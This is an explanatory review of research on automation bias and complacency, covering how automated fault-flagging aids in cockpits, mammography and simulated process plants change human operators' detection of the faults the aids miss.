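# How automated error detection can make people worse at finding the errors it misses

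## What the effect is and how it is measured

A spelling checker underlines words that its rules class as wrong, but it misses some mistakes. If someone types "recieve", and then "there" where "their" belongs, the checker may underline only "recieve", because "there" is a correctly spelled word. The writer has to find the second mistake by reading. In some experiments, people using such a checker found fewer of the mistakes it left unmarked than people reading without one. Researchers have looked for the same effect, or a similar one, in cockpits, process plants, breast screening, prescribing, colonoscopy and code review.

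### Terms

An aid is a system that inspects the same material as a person and marks suspected faults. The operator is the person who uses the aid and makes the final decision, with access to both the raw evidence and the aid's output. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) describes this arrangement in medical screening, vehicle collision alarms and luggage checks. A prompt is the mark, alarm or comment that points to a suspected fault. A real fault without a prompt is an unflagged fault, also called the aid's miss or false negative. A prompt where nothing is wrong is a false alarm.

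Sensitivity is the share of real faults that an aid or a person catches, and specificity is the share of fault-free cases that they correctly pass. An aid estimates how likely an item is to be a fault and issues a prompt when that estimate exceeds a threshold. Designers trade sensitivity against specificity when they set the threshold, because a lower one catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

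An omission error is a failure to act on a fault because the aid did not signal it, as when the writer leaves "there" standing. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, as when the writer "corrects" a surname that was right. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) connect these errors to Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Operators comply when they act on a warning, and they rely when they take no action because the system gives no warning. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

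Such errors may stem from complacency or automation bias, two terms that authors use loosely. Complacency here means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, and missing failures as a result. An operator who checks as often as the failure rate warrants will still miss a few failures but is not complacent. Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on how to measure complacency. They also report Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be a defect of the tool.

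Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. This sense comes from Mosier and colleagues, who brought the phrase into use in the 1990s with a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Their definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A radiologist who carefully examines a whole image but then drops a suspicion because no prompt appeared shows automation bias without complacency. Others define the term by its result. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues say automation bias occurs when an operator makes more errors with a device than without it. Under that definition, automation bias is the effect itself, so it cannot also explain the effect.

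Skill loss, or deskilling, is a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with an aid.

### Two claims that need different data

One claim about automated error detection is that operators find fewer unflagged faults while the aid is on, and another is that they perform worse once it is taken away. Neither claim implies the other. An editor may skim the unmarked lines while a checker is running but proofread as well as ever with it switched off. A physician may miss nothing extra while using an aid and still become worse at working alone. Writers often conflate the two claims. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for instance, covers under one heading both over-reliance on automation and the weakened skill of people who get control back.

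To test the claim about unflagged faults, researchers need faults whose location they know, a record of which ones the aid flagged, results from operators with the aid, and a baseline from comparable operators without it. Real faults are often too rare for this, so researchers may insert artificial ones, called seeded faults, into real or simulated work. One session can be enough. The same people can also be tested both with and without the aid. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without computer support.

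Researchers also have to check that the operator found the fault itself, because a reader can be right to recall a patient for tests and still have missed the cancer. When Alberdi and colleagues went through the written reports on the cancer cases from that study, they found that about 13.5% of the recall decisions were based on a harmless feature.

Skill loss takes longer to test. Researchers need to measure people's unaided performance before the aid is introduced and again after a period of use. They should also measure a group that works without the aid over the same period, because changes in staff and workload can also affect performance. It does not matter here which faults the aid would have flagged, because no aid is running during the measurements.

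Both worries appear in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is not working. Skills also deteriorate without use, and operators have to take over when the process is already going wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest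 investment in training.

Bainbridge relied on earlier studies and reasoning, not a new experiment, and wrote mainly about operators supervising machines that did the job. Unlike those machines, an aid that marks errors leaves the person to do the searching. Engineers saw this kind of automation, which assists experts instead of replacing them, as a partial remedy, but only measurement can show whether it is one.

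### Why the comparison must use the same faults

If operators working with an aid find a smaller share of the unflagged faults than of the flagged ones, that doesn't by itself show that the aid did harm, because the unflagged faults may be harder to find. Suppose there are 100 faults, 80 easy and 20 hard, and operators find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones with or without the aid. If the aid flags 76 of the easy faults and 4 of the hard ones, operators will find 87% of the flagged faults and only 42% of the unflagged ones.

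Real aids resemble this one to some degree. The mammogram program that Alberdi and colleagues studied tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway, and it failed to mark most of those that readers missed unaided. Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, a news item on another mammography experiment, reports the same pattern. Doctors working without the program identified 82.7% of the cancers that it marked and 37.4% of those that it did not. Most of the gap between marked and unmarked cancers therefore existed before anyone saw a prompt. With the program on, the detection rate for unmarked cancers fell to 30.1%, and only that drop of 7.3 percentage points is evidence of the effect.

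Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) put the warning in mathematical form in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They compared how often a reader fails after the machine has failed with how often the reader fails after it has succeeded. A large difference may mean that the machine's prompts strongly affect the reader, or only that the sample mixes easy cases with hard ones.

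Alberdi and colleagues gave readers a set of films with many cancers that the program had failed to mark. The readers could always see the program's output, and they did strikingly badly. Nobody could say why until an equivalent group read the same films without the output and did better.

### The net effect on detection

An aid can lower the detection of unflagged faults and still raise detection overall. Let s be the aid's sensitivity. Let a and f be the shares of flagged faults that operators find with the aid and without it, and let u0 and u1 be the shares of unflagged faults that they find without the aid and with it. With the aid, operators find a share sa + (1 − s)u1 of all faults. Without it they find sf + (1 − s)u0. The difference is the net effect:

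s(a − f) − (1 − s)(u0 − u1)

The left-hand part is the gain on flagged faults and the right-hand part is the loss on unflagged ones, each weighted by how common those faults are. The following table applies the formula to 100 faults, using the invented values a = 0.95, f = 0.75, u0 = 0.5 and u1 = 0.3.

| Faults found, out of 100 (invented numbers) | s = 0.8 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, without the aid | 60 | 30 |
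| Flagged, with the aid | 76 | 38 |
| Unflagged, without the aid | 10 | 30 |
| Unflagged, with the aid | 6 | 18 |
| All, without the aid | 70 | 60 |
| All, with the aid | 82 | 56 |
| Net effect | +12 | −4 |

In both columns, operators' detection of unflagged faults falls by 20 percentage points. Overall detection rises by 12 points with the aid that flags 80 faults and falls by 4 with the aid that flags 40. The break-even sensitivity is (u0 − u1) / [(a − f) + (u0 − u1)], which is 0.5 here. The unaided totals differ (70 and 60), so the columns represent two different sets of faults, not one aid at two settings. Making an aid more sensitive moves faults from the unflagged group to the flagged group, which also changes f and u0.

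Patient Care gives all four terms for a real program. With the program on, detection of marked cancers rose 0.4 points, from 82.7% to 83.1%, while detection of unmarked cancers fell 7.3 points. The program would have had to mark about 95% of cancers for the gain to offset the loss. That result is fragile because the measured gain is so small. If the gain had been 2 points, marking 78% would have been enough.

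A single average can also mislead because prompts may help readers much more on some cases than on others. Strigini and colleagues show this with a hypothetical cancer-screening program. Nine in ten cases are easy, one in ten is difficult, and readers miss 18.9% of cancers overall. On easy cases, readers miss 14% of cancers after a correct prompt and 18% when the prompt is missing. On difficult cases, the figures are 40% and 90%. Cutting the program's own misses on easy cases by a factor of ten lowers the readers' overall miss rate only to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. The proper method is to work out the net effect for each class of fault and add up the results, weighted by how common each class is.

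The value of u1 may also change when the aid improves. Operators may become less attentive as they notice that the aid fails less often, although Strigini and colleagues doubt that mammogram readers see enough cancers to notice. The formula leaves out the consequences of false alarms and gives every fault equal weight. If the unflagged faults are the more dangerous ones, an aid with a positive net effect can still increase the total harm.

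### Candidate mechanisms

An operator with an aid may search less, stopping sooner or skipping part of the material. Complacency is one possible reason, but Alberdi and colleagues list others that don't require trust in the aid. For example, false alarms use up time and concentration, and some operators knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks.

Eye-tracking evidence on this is mixed. Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), recorded radiologists' gaze as they read mammograms. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2025), their gaze covered 11.1% of the breast area without AI and 9.5% with it, while their accuracy improved. In contrast, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), found that readers' gaze covered 10.5 percentage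 points more of the lungs on chest X-rays when boxes marked suspected lesions. But the study had only three readers, all of whom read the images with boxes before reading them without, and it analysed gaze only where the box was correct. Its results on twelve lesions that the software missed without drawing a false box elsewhere bear more directly on the effect. One reader found eight of these without the boxes displayed and two with them, while the other two readers found slightly more with them. Twelve lesions are too few to settle anything, but the results suggest that an average over readers can hide a large effect on one of them.

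Prompts may also redirect attention without reducing the total effort. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes how a cue can lead people to prioritise one area and search less elsewhere, which helps when the cue is correct and produces a miss when it is misplaced. A theory that treats complacency as a matter of attention, developed largely from cockpit simulations, builds on a similar idea. The cue may also affect judgement. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility*, participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when an incorrect cue was present, so they had found the mass but misjudged it.

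Operators can take the absence of a prompt as reassurance, and to some extent they should. Suppose an aid has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%, and 1 in 100 of the items it checks contains a fault. A prompt raises the chance of a fault from 1% to about 1.8%, while silence lowers it to 0.2%, so silence is the more informative signal. Relying on silence becomes a problem when an operator has noticed something, cannot decide whether it is a fault, and lets the missing prompt decide. If the aid tends to fail on hard cases, silence deserves the least weight in those cases. Alberdi and colleagues add that operators who expect prompts may demand stronger evidence before they act on their own, perhaps without being aware of it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias among clinicians is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

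The rarity of the remaining errors may also contribute, because an aid that catches most faults leaves few for the operator to find alone, and people often miss rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low share of targets (1–30%) and a medium one (40–60%). It separated how well people tell targets from other items from how much evidence they demand before answering "present". Rarity greatly raised the demand for evidence, by 1.80 standard deviations, but had no consistent effect on the ability to tell targets apart. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals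 and novices.

The figure of 1.80 may be too high, because the most extreme shifts came from small studies, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The shift was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. These studies varied how often targets appeared, so the finding applies to automated aids only if operators treat unflagged faults as a separate, rare class.

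Of the possible mechanisms, loss of practice most directly predicts worse performance after the aid is gone, though habits of looking that people form with an aid could conceivably persist too. Bainbridge attributed the loss to the fact that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and acquire this sort of knowledge only by doing the work and seeing how it turns out. She thought the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A before-and-after study of experienced staff would not detect newcomers' failure to acquire these skills, because people who have always worked with the aid have no earlier unaided performance to compare.

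## Monitoring engines and instruments in simulated cockpits

NASA was already classifying some aviation incidents as complacency in the 1970s. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency made operators miss failures. They gave people three flight tasks at once, automated one of them and made the automation fail occasionally.

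### Watching gauges while flying

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report for the US Navy, describes the main experiment. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centred on a screen while they pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Another window showed four temperature and pressure gauges with pointers that wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before the fault disappeared.

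For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

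The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the other eleven, people with variable-reliability automation found more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. According to the 1993 article, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Several simpler explanations for the variable group's better detection do not fit. Both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation, and they responded equally quickly. The variable group did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so it did not neglect those tasks to watch the gauges. Having more faults to find does not explain the difference either, because people whose automation had constant low reliability had to find seven per block and still did badly, while the variable group had to find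 an average of 4.5.

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch. Detection was then very efficient, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The problem therefore depended on having other work to do.

These experiments mainly compare one kind of automation with another. They show that unchanging automation produces worse monitoring than changing automation, but not how many of the same faults people would have found without automation. The ten minutes of manual practice are only a rough baseline, since participants did them before the long sessions began. In related work, May and colleagues (1993) found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but that even with quite unreliable automation they detected fewer than people monitoring manually.

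Parasuraman and colleagues also switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group. A habit of looking elsewhere may have persisted for a while, although 20 minutes is far too short to show skill loss.

### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and others on a more direct test. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 events in all. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do,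 and the other half had only the map and gauges.

The aid failed to announce six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leave 59%.)

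Unlike the gauge experiments, this comparison covers the same faults with and without the aid, and the difference is large. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the difference should "set off alarm bells" about the design of modern cockpits. But the students with the aid still did better overall, as the scores for each type of event show.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid | Difference |
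|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly announced by the aid | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| Missed by the aid | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Wrong instruction from the aid | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

The unaided score of 6.0 for the third type is the total minus the scores for the first two types. This makes sense because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Commission errors lowered the aided group's score more than omission errors did. On average, aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

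Leaving aside the aid's wrong instructions, its benefits would have balanced the omission errors if it had announced about 75% of the events. It announced 94%. The break-even figure is rough because Skitka scored announced and unannounced events differently, counting any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong button press, but only the correct response to an announced one. This may explain why students without an aid scored 97% on the six unannounced events but only 82% on the 88 others. It does not explain the gap between the groups, since the same rule applied to both.

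The aid did not significantly change how well students steered, and students with and without it rated the work as equally difficult. On average, students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed many of the events it did not announce.

### Professional pilots and two-person crews

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on pilots trained on "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens. Unlike students, pilots have careers and passengers to worry about, but they also made omission and commission errors in simulated flights. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation,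 and more careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. The experiment also had no group flying without automation, so it shows that experts make such errors but not how many the automation caused.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, came closer to measuring this with experienced air traffic controllers. Their aid warned of aircraft on course to come too close together. When it worked, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked manually. This supports the students' results, although one kind of conflict is weak evidence of how large the effect is in general.

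Airliners normally carry two pilots, so a second person might catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone, all using an imperfect aid. In each pair, both people had to monitor the instruments, but only one steered and pressed the buttons. The other did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all conditions, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and pairs did no better than individuals.

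The same experiment tried three kinds of training. Some participants were told they could check the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Only the training about errors made a difference. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported these results in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

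It is easier to see how training could prevent commission errors than omission errors, because a wrong instruction is itself a cue for when and what to check. An unannounced event comes with no such cue, so people have to keep looking at the instruments throughout the flight to catch it.

The null result for pairs is less conclusive than it may seem. The multiplications gave the second person a reason to look away, and each person may have left the monitoring to the other, as people in groups often do. A co-pilot with a fixed duty to read certain instruments aloud might do better. Skitka says that professional pilots flying in pairs in a NASA simulator also made omission and commission errors, but that experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

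### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought these findings together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because, in both, people pay too little attention to the information they need to check the automation.

A person who is steering, managing fuel and watching gauges cannot attend fully to all three at once. If the gauges are automated and the steering is not, the operator can usually neglect the gauges without consequence, but neglecting the steering causes problems immediately. While the automation works well, the operator learns that checking the gauges rarely reveals anything, comes to trust the automation and shifts attention to the manual tasks. The operator then checks the gauges less often, and the habit strengthens because nothing bad follows. When the automation finally fails,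 the operator may not look in time. Noticing a failure can reverse this process by lowering trust, but an operator who misses the failure may never get that correction.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, some people rely on machines more readily than others, and fatigue or workload can also matter. The account therefore does not predict that everyone will miss the same failures.

The part about competing tasks has good support, since the problem disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. The experiment with variable reliability also fits. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted its result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device if it behaves the same way each time. People are less likely to form one when the automation keeps changing. Researchers have also tried to interrupt this process by returning the automated task to the operator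 at intervals.

The evidence on trust is mixed. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. But in the 1992 experiment, people whose automation always caught 14 of 16 faults did no worse at finding the missed ones than people whose automation always caught 9. If people trust more reliable automation more, the second group should have looked more often and found more. The experiment had only 24 people spread over four schedules, so it could easily have missed such a difference, which May and colleagues did find.

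Skitka's correlations are harder to interpret. Students who thought that the aid made their responses more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map, made more errors of both kinds. The report's table also shows negative correlations between errors and the share of events on which students thought the aid had failed. This would mean that students who saw the aid as less reliable made fewer errors, as the attentional account predicts. But according to the text, students who thought it most reliable made the fewest errors. Unless the table is mislabeled, it contradicts the text, so these figures are weak evidence for either view.

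People can miss a failure because they look at an instrument less often, but they can also look at it without taking in what it shows. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated gauges from the edge of the display to the centre, where they were easier to see. People with constant-reliability automation still monitored poorly, so the earlier result did not depend on the gauges being off to one side. The experiment had only twelve participants, and they may not have looked at the gauges even when these were in the centre.

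Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the gaze of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the indicators that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode, and in other cases they looked at the indicator but did not process it deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do next. The cockpit displayed these mode changes, so they differ from faults that an automated aid fails to flag. Still, the results show why counting looks can overestimate how much an operator has checked.

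### How often should an operator look?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers infer complacency from missed failures. They argued that a miss alone does not prove complacency, because an operator with several instruments cannot watch them all all the time. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often.

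Suppose participants in the 1992 gauge task could spot a fault at a glance. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a glance every ten seconds would catch them all, and a glance every 30 seconds would catch about a third. When the automation missed two faults in ten minutes, only one glance in 30 would find a fault. When it missed seven, about one in nine would. Glancing was worthwhile only if catching a fault was worth the effort of more than 30 glances in the first case, or more than about nine in the second. The instructions did not specify how much catching a fault mattered, and they told participants to focus on the other two tasks. A participant who largely ignored the gauges may have been following those instructions sensibly.

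Bagheri and Jamieson built a standard of this kind in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The rough calculation above shows how this can happen. If missing a fault is worse than making 30 glances, the best policy is to look every ten seconds in both cases, even though most glances find nothing.

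Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance of people with constant, highly reliable automation. Applying the model to earlier data, they found that these people monitored less efficiently, which seemed to suggest complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse as trust builds up. Perhaps these people were slow to learn to divide their attention well, in which case they would need more practice with the whole set of tasks rather than warnings against trusting the machine.

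Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), who used a simulated process plant, also met Moray and Inagaki's standard. They specified in advance which readings an operator needed in order to check the aid's diagnosis, then recorded which ones the operator opened. Parasuraman's and Skitka's groups did not meet it in their experiments, because they inferred poor monitoring from missed events.

People who missed more faults in those experiments seem to have gained little in exchange, which partly answers the objection. If they had been sensibly saving their attention for more important work, they should have done that work better. In Skitka's experiment, the unaided students noticed nearly all of the six critical events and steered about as well as the students with the aid. In the 1992 experiment, the variable-reliability group caught more faults without doing measurably worse at steering or fuel management.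 This is not proof, because a small benefit could have escaped measurement, and people may value a rest that does not show up in any score.

The objection concerns the explanation more than the effect. Whether or not Skitka's students were complacent, they found fewer of the same unannounced events when they had an aid. A designer who wants operators to catch those events has a problem either way, but the remedy may depend on the cause. If operators look too seldom, training or a change in the automation might help. If they are already dividing their attention as well as anyone could, they need fewer tasks, better displays or a more sensitive aid.

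### A result in the opposite direction

Unlike some other early experiments, *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection* (Fuld, Liu and Wickens, 1987) found that people were more sensitive to errors in an automatic mode than in a manual one. Nine people did a computer-based decision task in both modes, with identical errors to detect. They rated the manual mode as more work.

Sensitivity here means how well people distinguish errors from correct events, not the share of errors they catch. Fuld and colleagues found that people were also more reluctant to report errors in the manual mode.

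Workload may explain much of the difference from the cockpit experiments. In a manual mode, people have to do the task and look for errors at the same time, so automating the task leaves them more attention for the errors. In the experiments by Parasuraman's group, automation took over the gauges that people needed to watch and left them two other tasks to do by hand. When the group removed those tasks, people detected failures very well. If this explanation is right, automation helps people find errors when it frees attention for checking and hinders them when it draws attention away from what needs checking.

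The kind of help may matter too. Skitka's aid announced nearly every event, so students could wait for an announcement instead of looking. People supervising a machine that does a task without pointing out its own errors have no announcement to wait for. Fuld and colleagues' result may therefore apply more to supervising such a machine than to using an aid that flags faults.

Earlier studies of flight control had also disagreed. According to *Lessons Lost*, a review from the American research organisation MITRE, Ephrath and Curry (1977) found that people detected failures better under automatic control. They concluded that a person's role in controlling the aircraft affected detection separately from workload. Kessel and Wickens (1978), in contrast, found that people were generally slower to detect a failure when they monitored a system than when they controlled it themselves. A person with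 a hand on the controls can feel that the system has begun to respond differently. Fuld and colleagues used a visual discrimination task, in which manual work would offer little extra information like this.

Their experiment had only nine participants, too few to show which of these explanations is right. But each person worked in both modes and faced the same errors, so the result is hard to attribute to differences between groups or in the difficulty of the errors. A useful follow-up would add an unrelated manual task to both modes. If competition for attention is the main cause, the advantage of the automatic mode should shrink or reverse when people also have that task to do.

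## Diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant

An operator who notices a fault may still have to find its cause and keep the system stable during the repair. Automated aids in process plants can help with both. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested what happens when such an aid names the wrong cause, and how well people manage faults when they have to work without it again.

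### The plant and the aid

The simulated plant keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. It automatically regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, but nine malfunctions can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen systems, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a faulty sensor. A master alarm lights up whenever one occurs. The operator then has to identify the malfunction and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the affected system by hand. If the operator chooses the wrong repair order, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues until the right repair is complete.

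The aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. One version does only this, another also lists the actions needed to manage the fault, and a third carries out those actions once the operator confirms. Researchers call this difference the degree of automation. It is higher when an aid does more of the work within one stage of a task, or when it extends to later stages, from analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

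To check a diagnosis, operators have to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. Two readings are enough for the simplest faults, and others need three or four. The hardest faults need two readings and two changes to the plant's controls, because the readings alone leave two possible causes. The readings are otherwise hidden, so the computer's log shows exactly which ones each operator opened. As side tasks, operators also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

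### Nineteen diagnoses, one of them wrong

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning to manage all the faults and passed a test on them. On another day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked without the aid in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, 42 students had one of the three versions of the aid and 14 continued without it. The aid diagnosed all 18 regular faults in these blocks correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra fault in the fourth block. The experimenters had told students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

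| What the aid provided | Average time to correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic actions | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

While the aid was right, students using it ordered the correct repair on the first try for nearly 100% of faults, compared with 91% for those working by hand. Students with the aid also found the cause faster and rated the work as less demanding. The most automated version helped most. It kept the oxygen level steadier because it did that job itself. Students using it also ordered repairs faster, and since all three versions gave the same diagnoses, they must have accepted those diagnoses sooner. With the hardest faults, they tended to skip the changes to the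 controls needed to confirm the cause.

When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Following a wrong diagnosis is a commission error, but it also leaves the real fault in place, with no prompt pointing to it.

The formula for the net effect also applies here, with correct diagnoses in place of flagged faults. The aid raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 36 when it was wrong, so it had to be right about 80% of the time to break even, and it was right 18 times out of 19. The estimate is rough because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, and students who saw more would probably have become more careful.

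The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, but with 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review did find one. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong information made pilots perform worse than they did without an aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action.

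### Looking without noticing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had left out some of the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual, as if they had seen nothing unexpected.

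Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what students had noticed when they accepted a wrong diagnosis. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated version of the aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had checked and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings, and four had checked them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

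These answers could partly reflect poor memory, or students may have reconstructed the readings from the diagnosis they had just accepted. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked, so forgetting alone cannot easily explain why four of the five students in the other group failed, although that group is very small.

The second experiment also varied students' experience with the aid. Half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. While the aid was right, the students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%. This result is one reason some researchers recommend exposing operators to an aid's failures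 during training.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow a wrong one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If success steadily made people careless, more students should have followed it after 20. But the groups were small, and 20 diagnoses may be too few for carelessness to build up.

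As expected, students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but these students kept checking carefully even as their trust returned. Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, found a different mismatch between trust and behaviour in a simulated chemical plant where one fault could set off many alarms at once. Her 20 participants reported less trust in an AI diagnostic tool when it was wrong, yet 85% followed its wrong diagnoses. Ung compared wrong diagnoses with correct ones, not with unaided work, so some of these participants might have made the same mistakes alone. Both experiments show that asking operators how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for recording what they do.

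### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no diagnosis. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens and colleagues, 2015) compared this failure with wrong advice in a similar process-control simulation. The aid first diagnosed several faults correctly. Then, without warning, it gave one group of participants wrong advice and another group none. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Missing advice slowed people down and modestly reduced their accuracy, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

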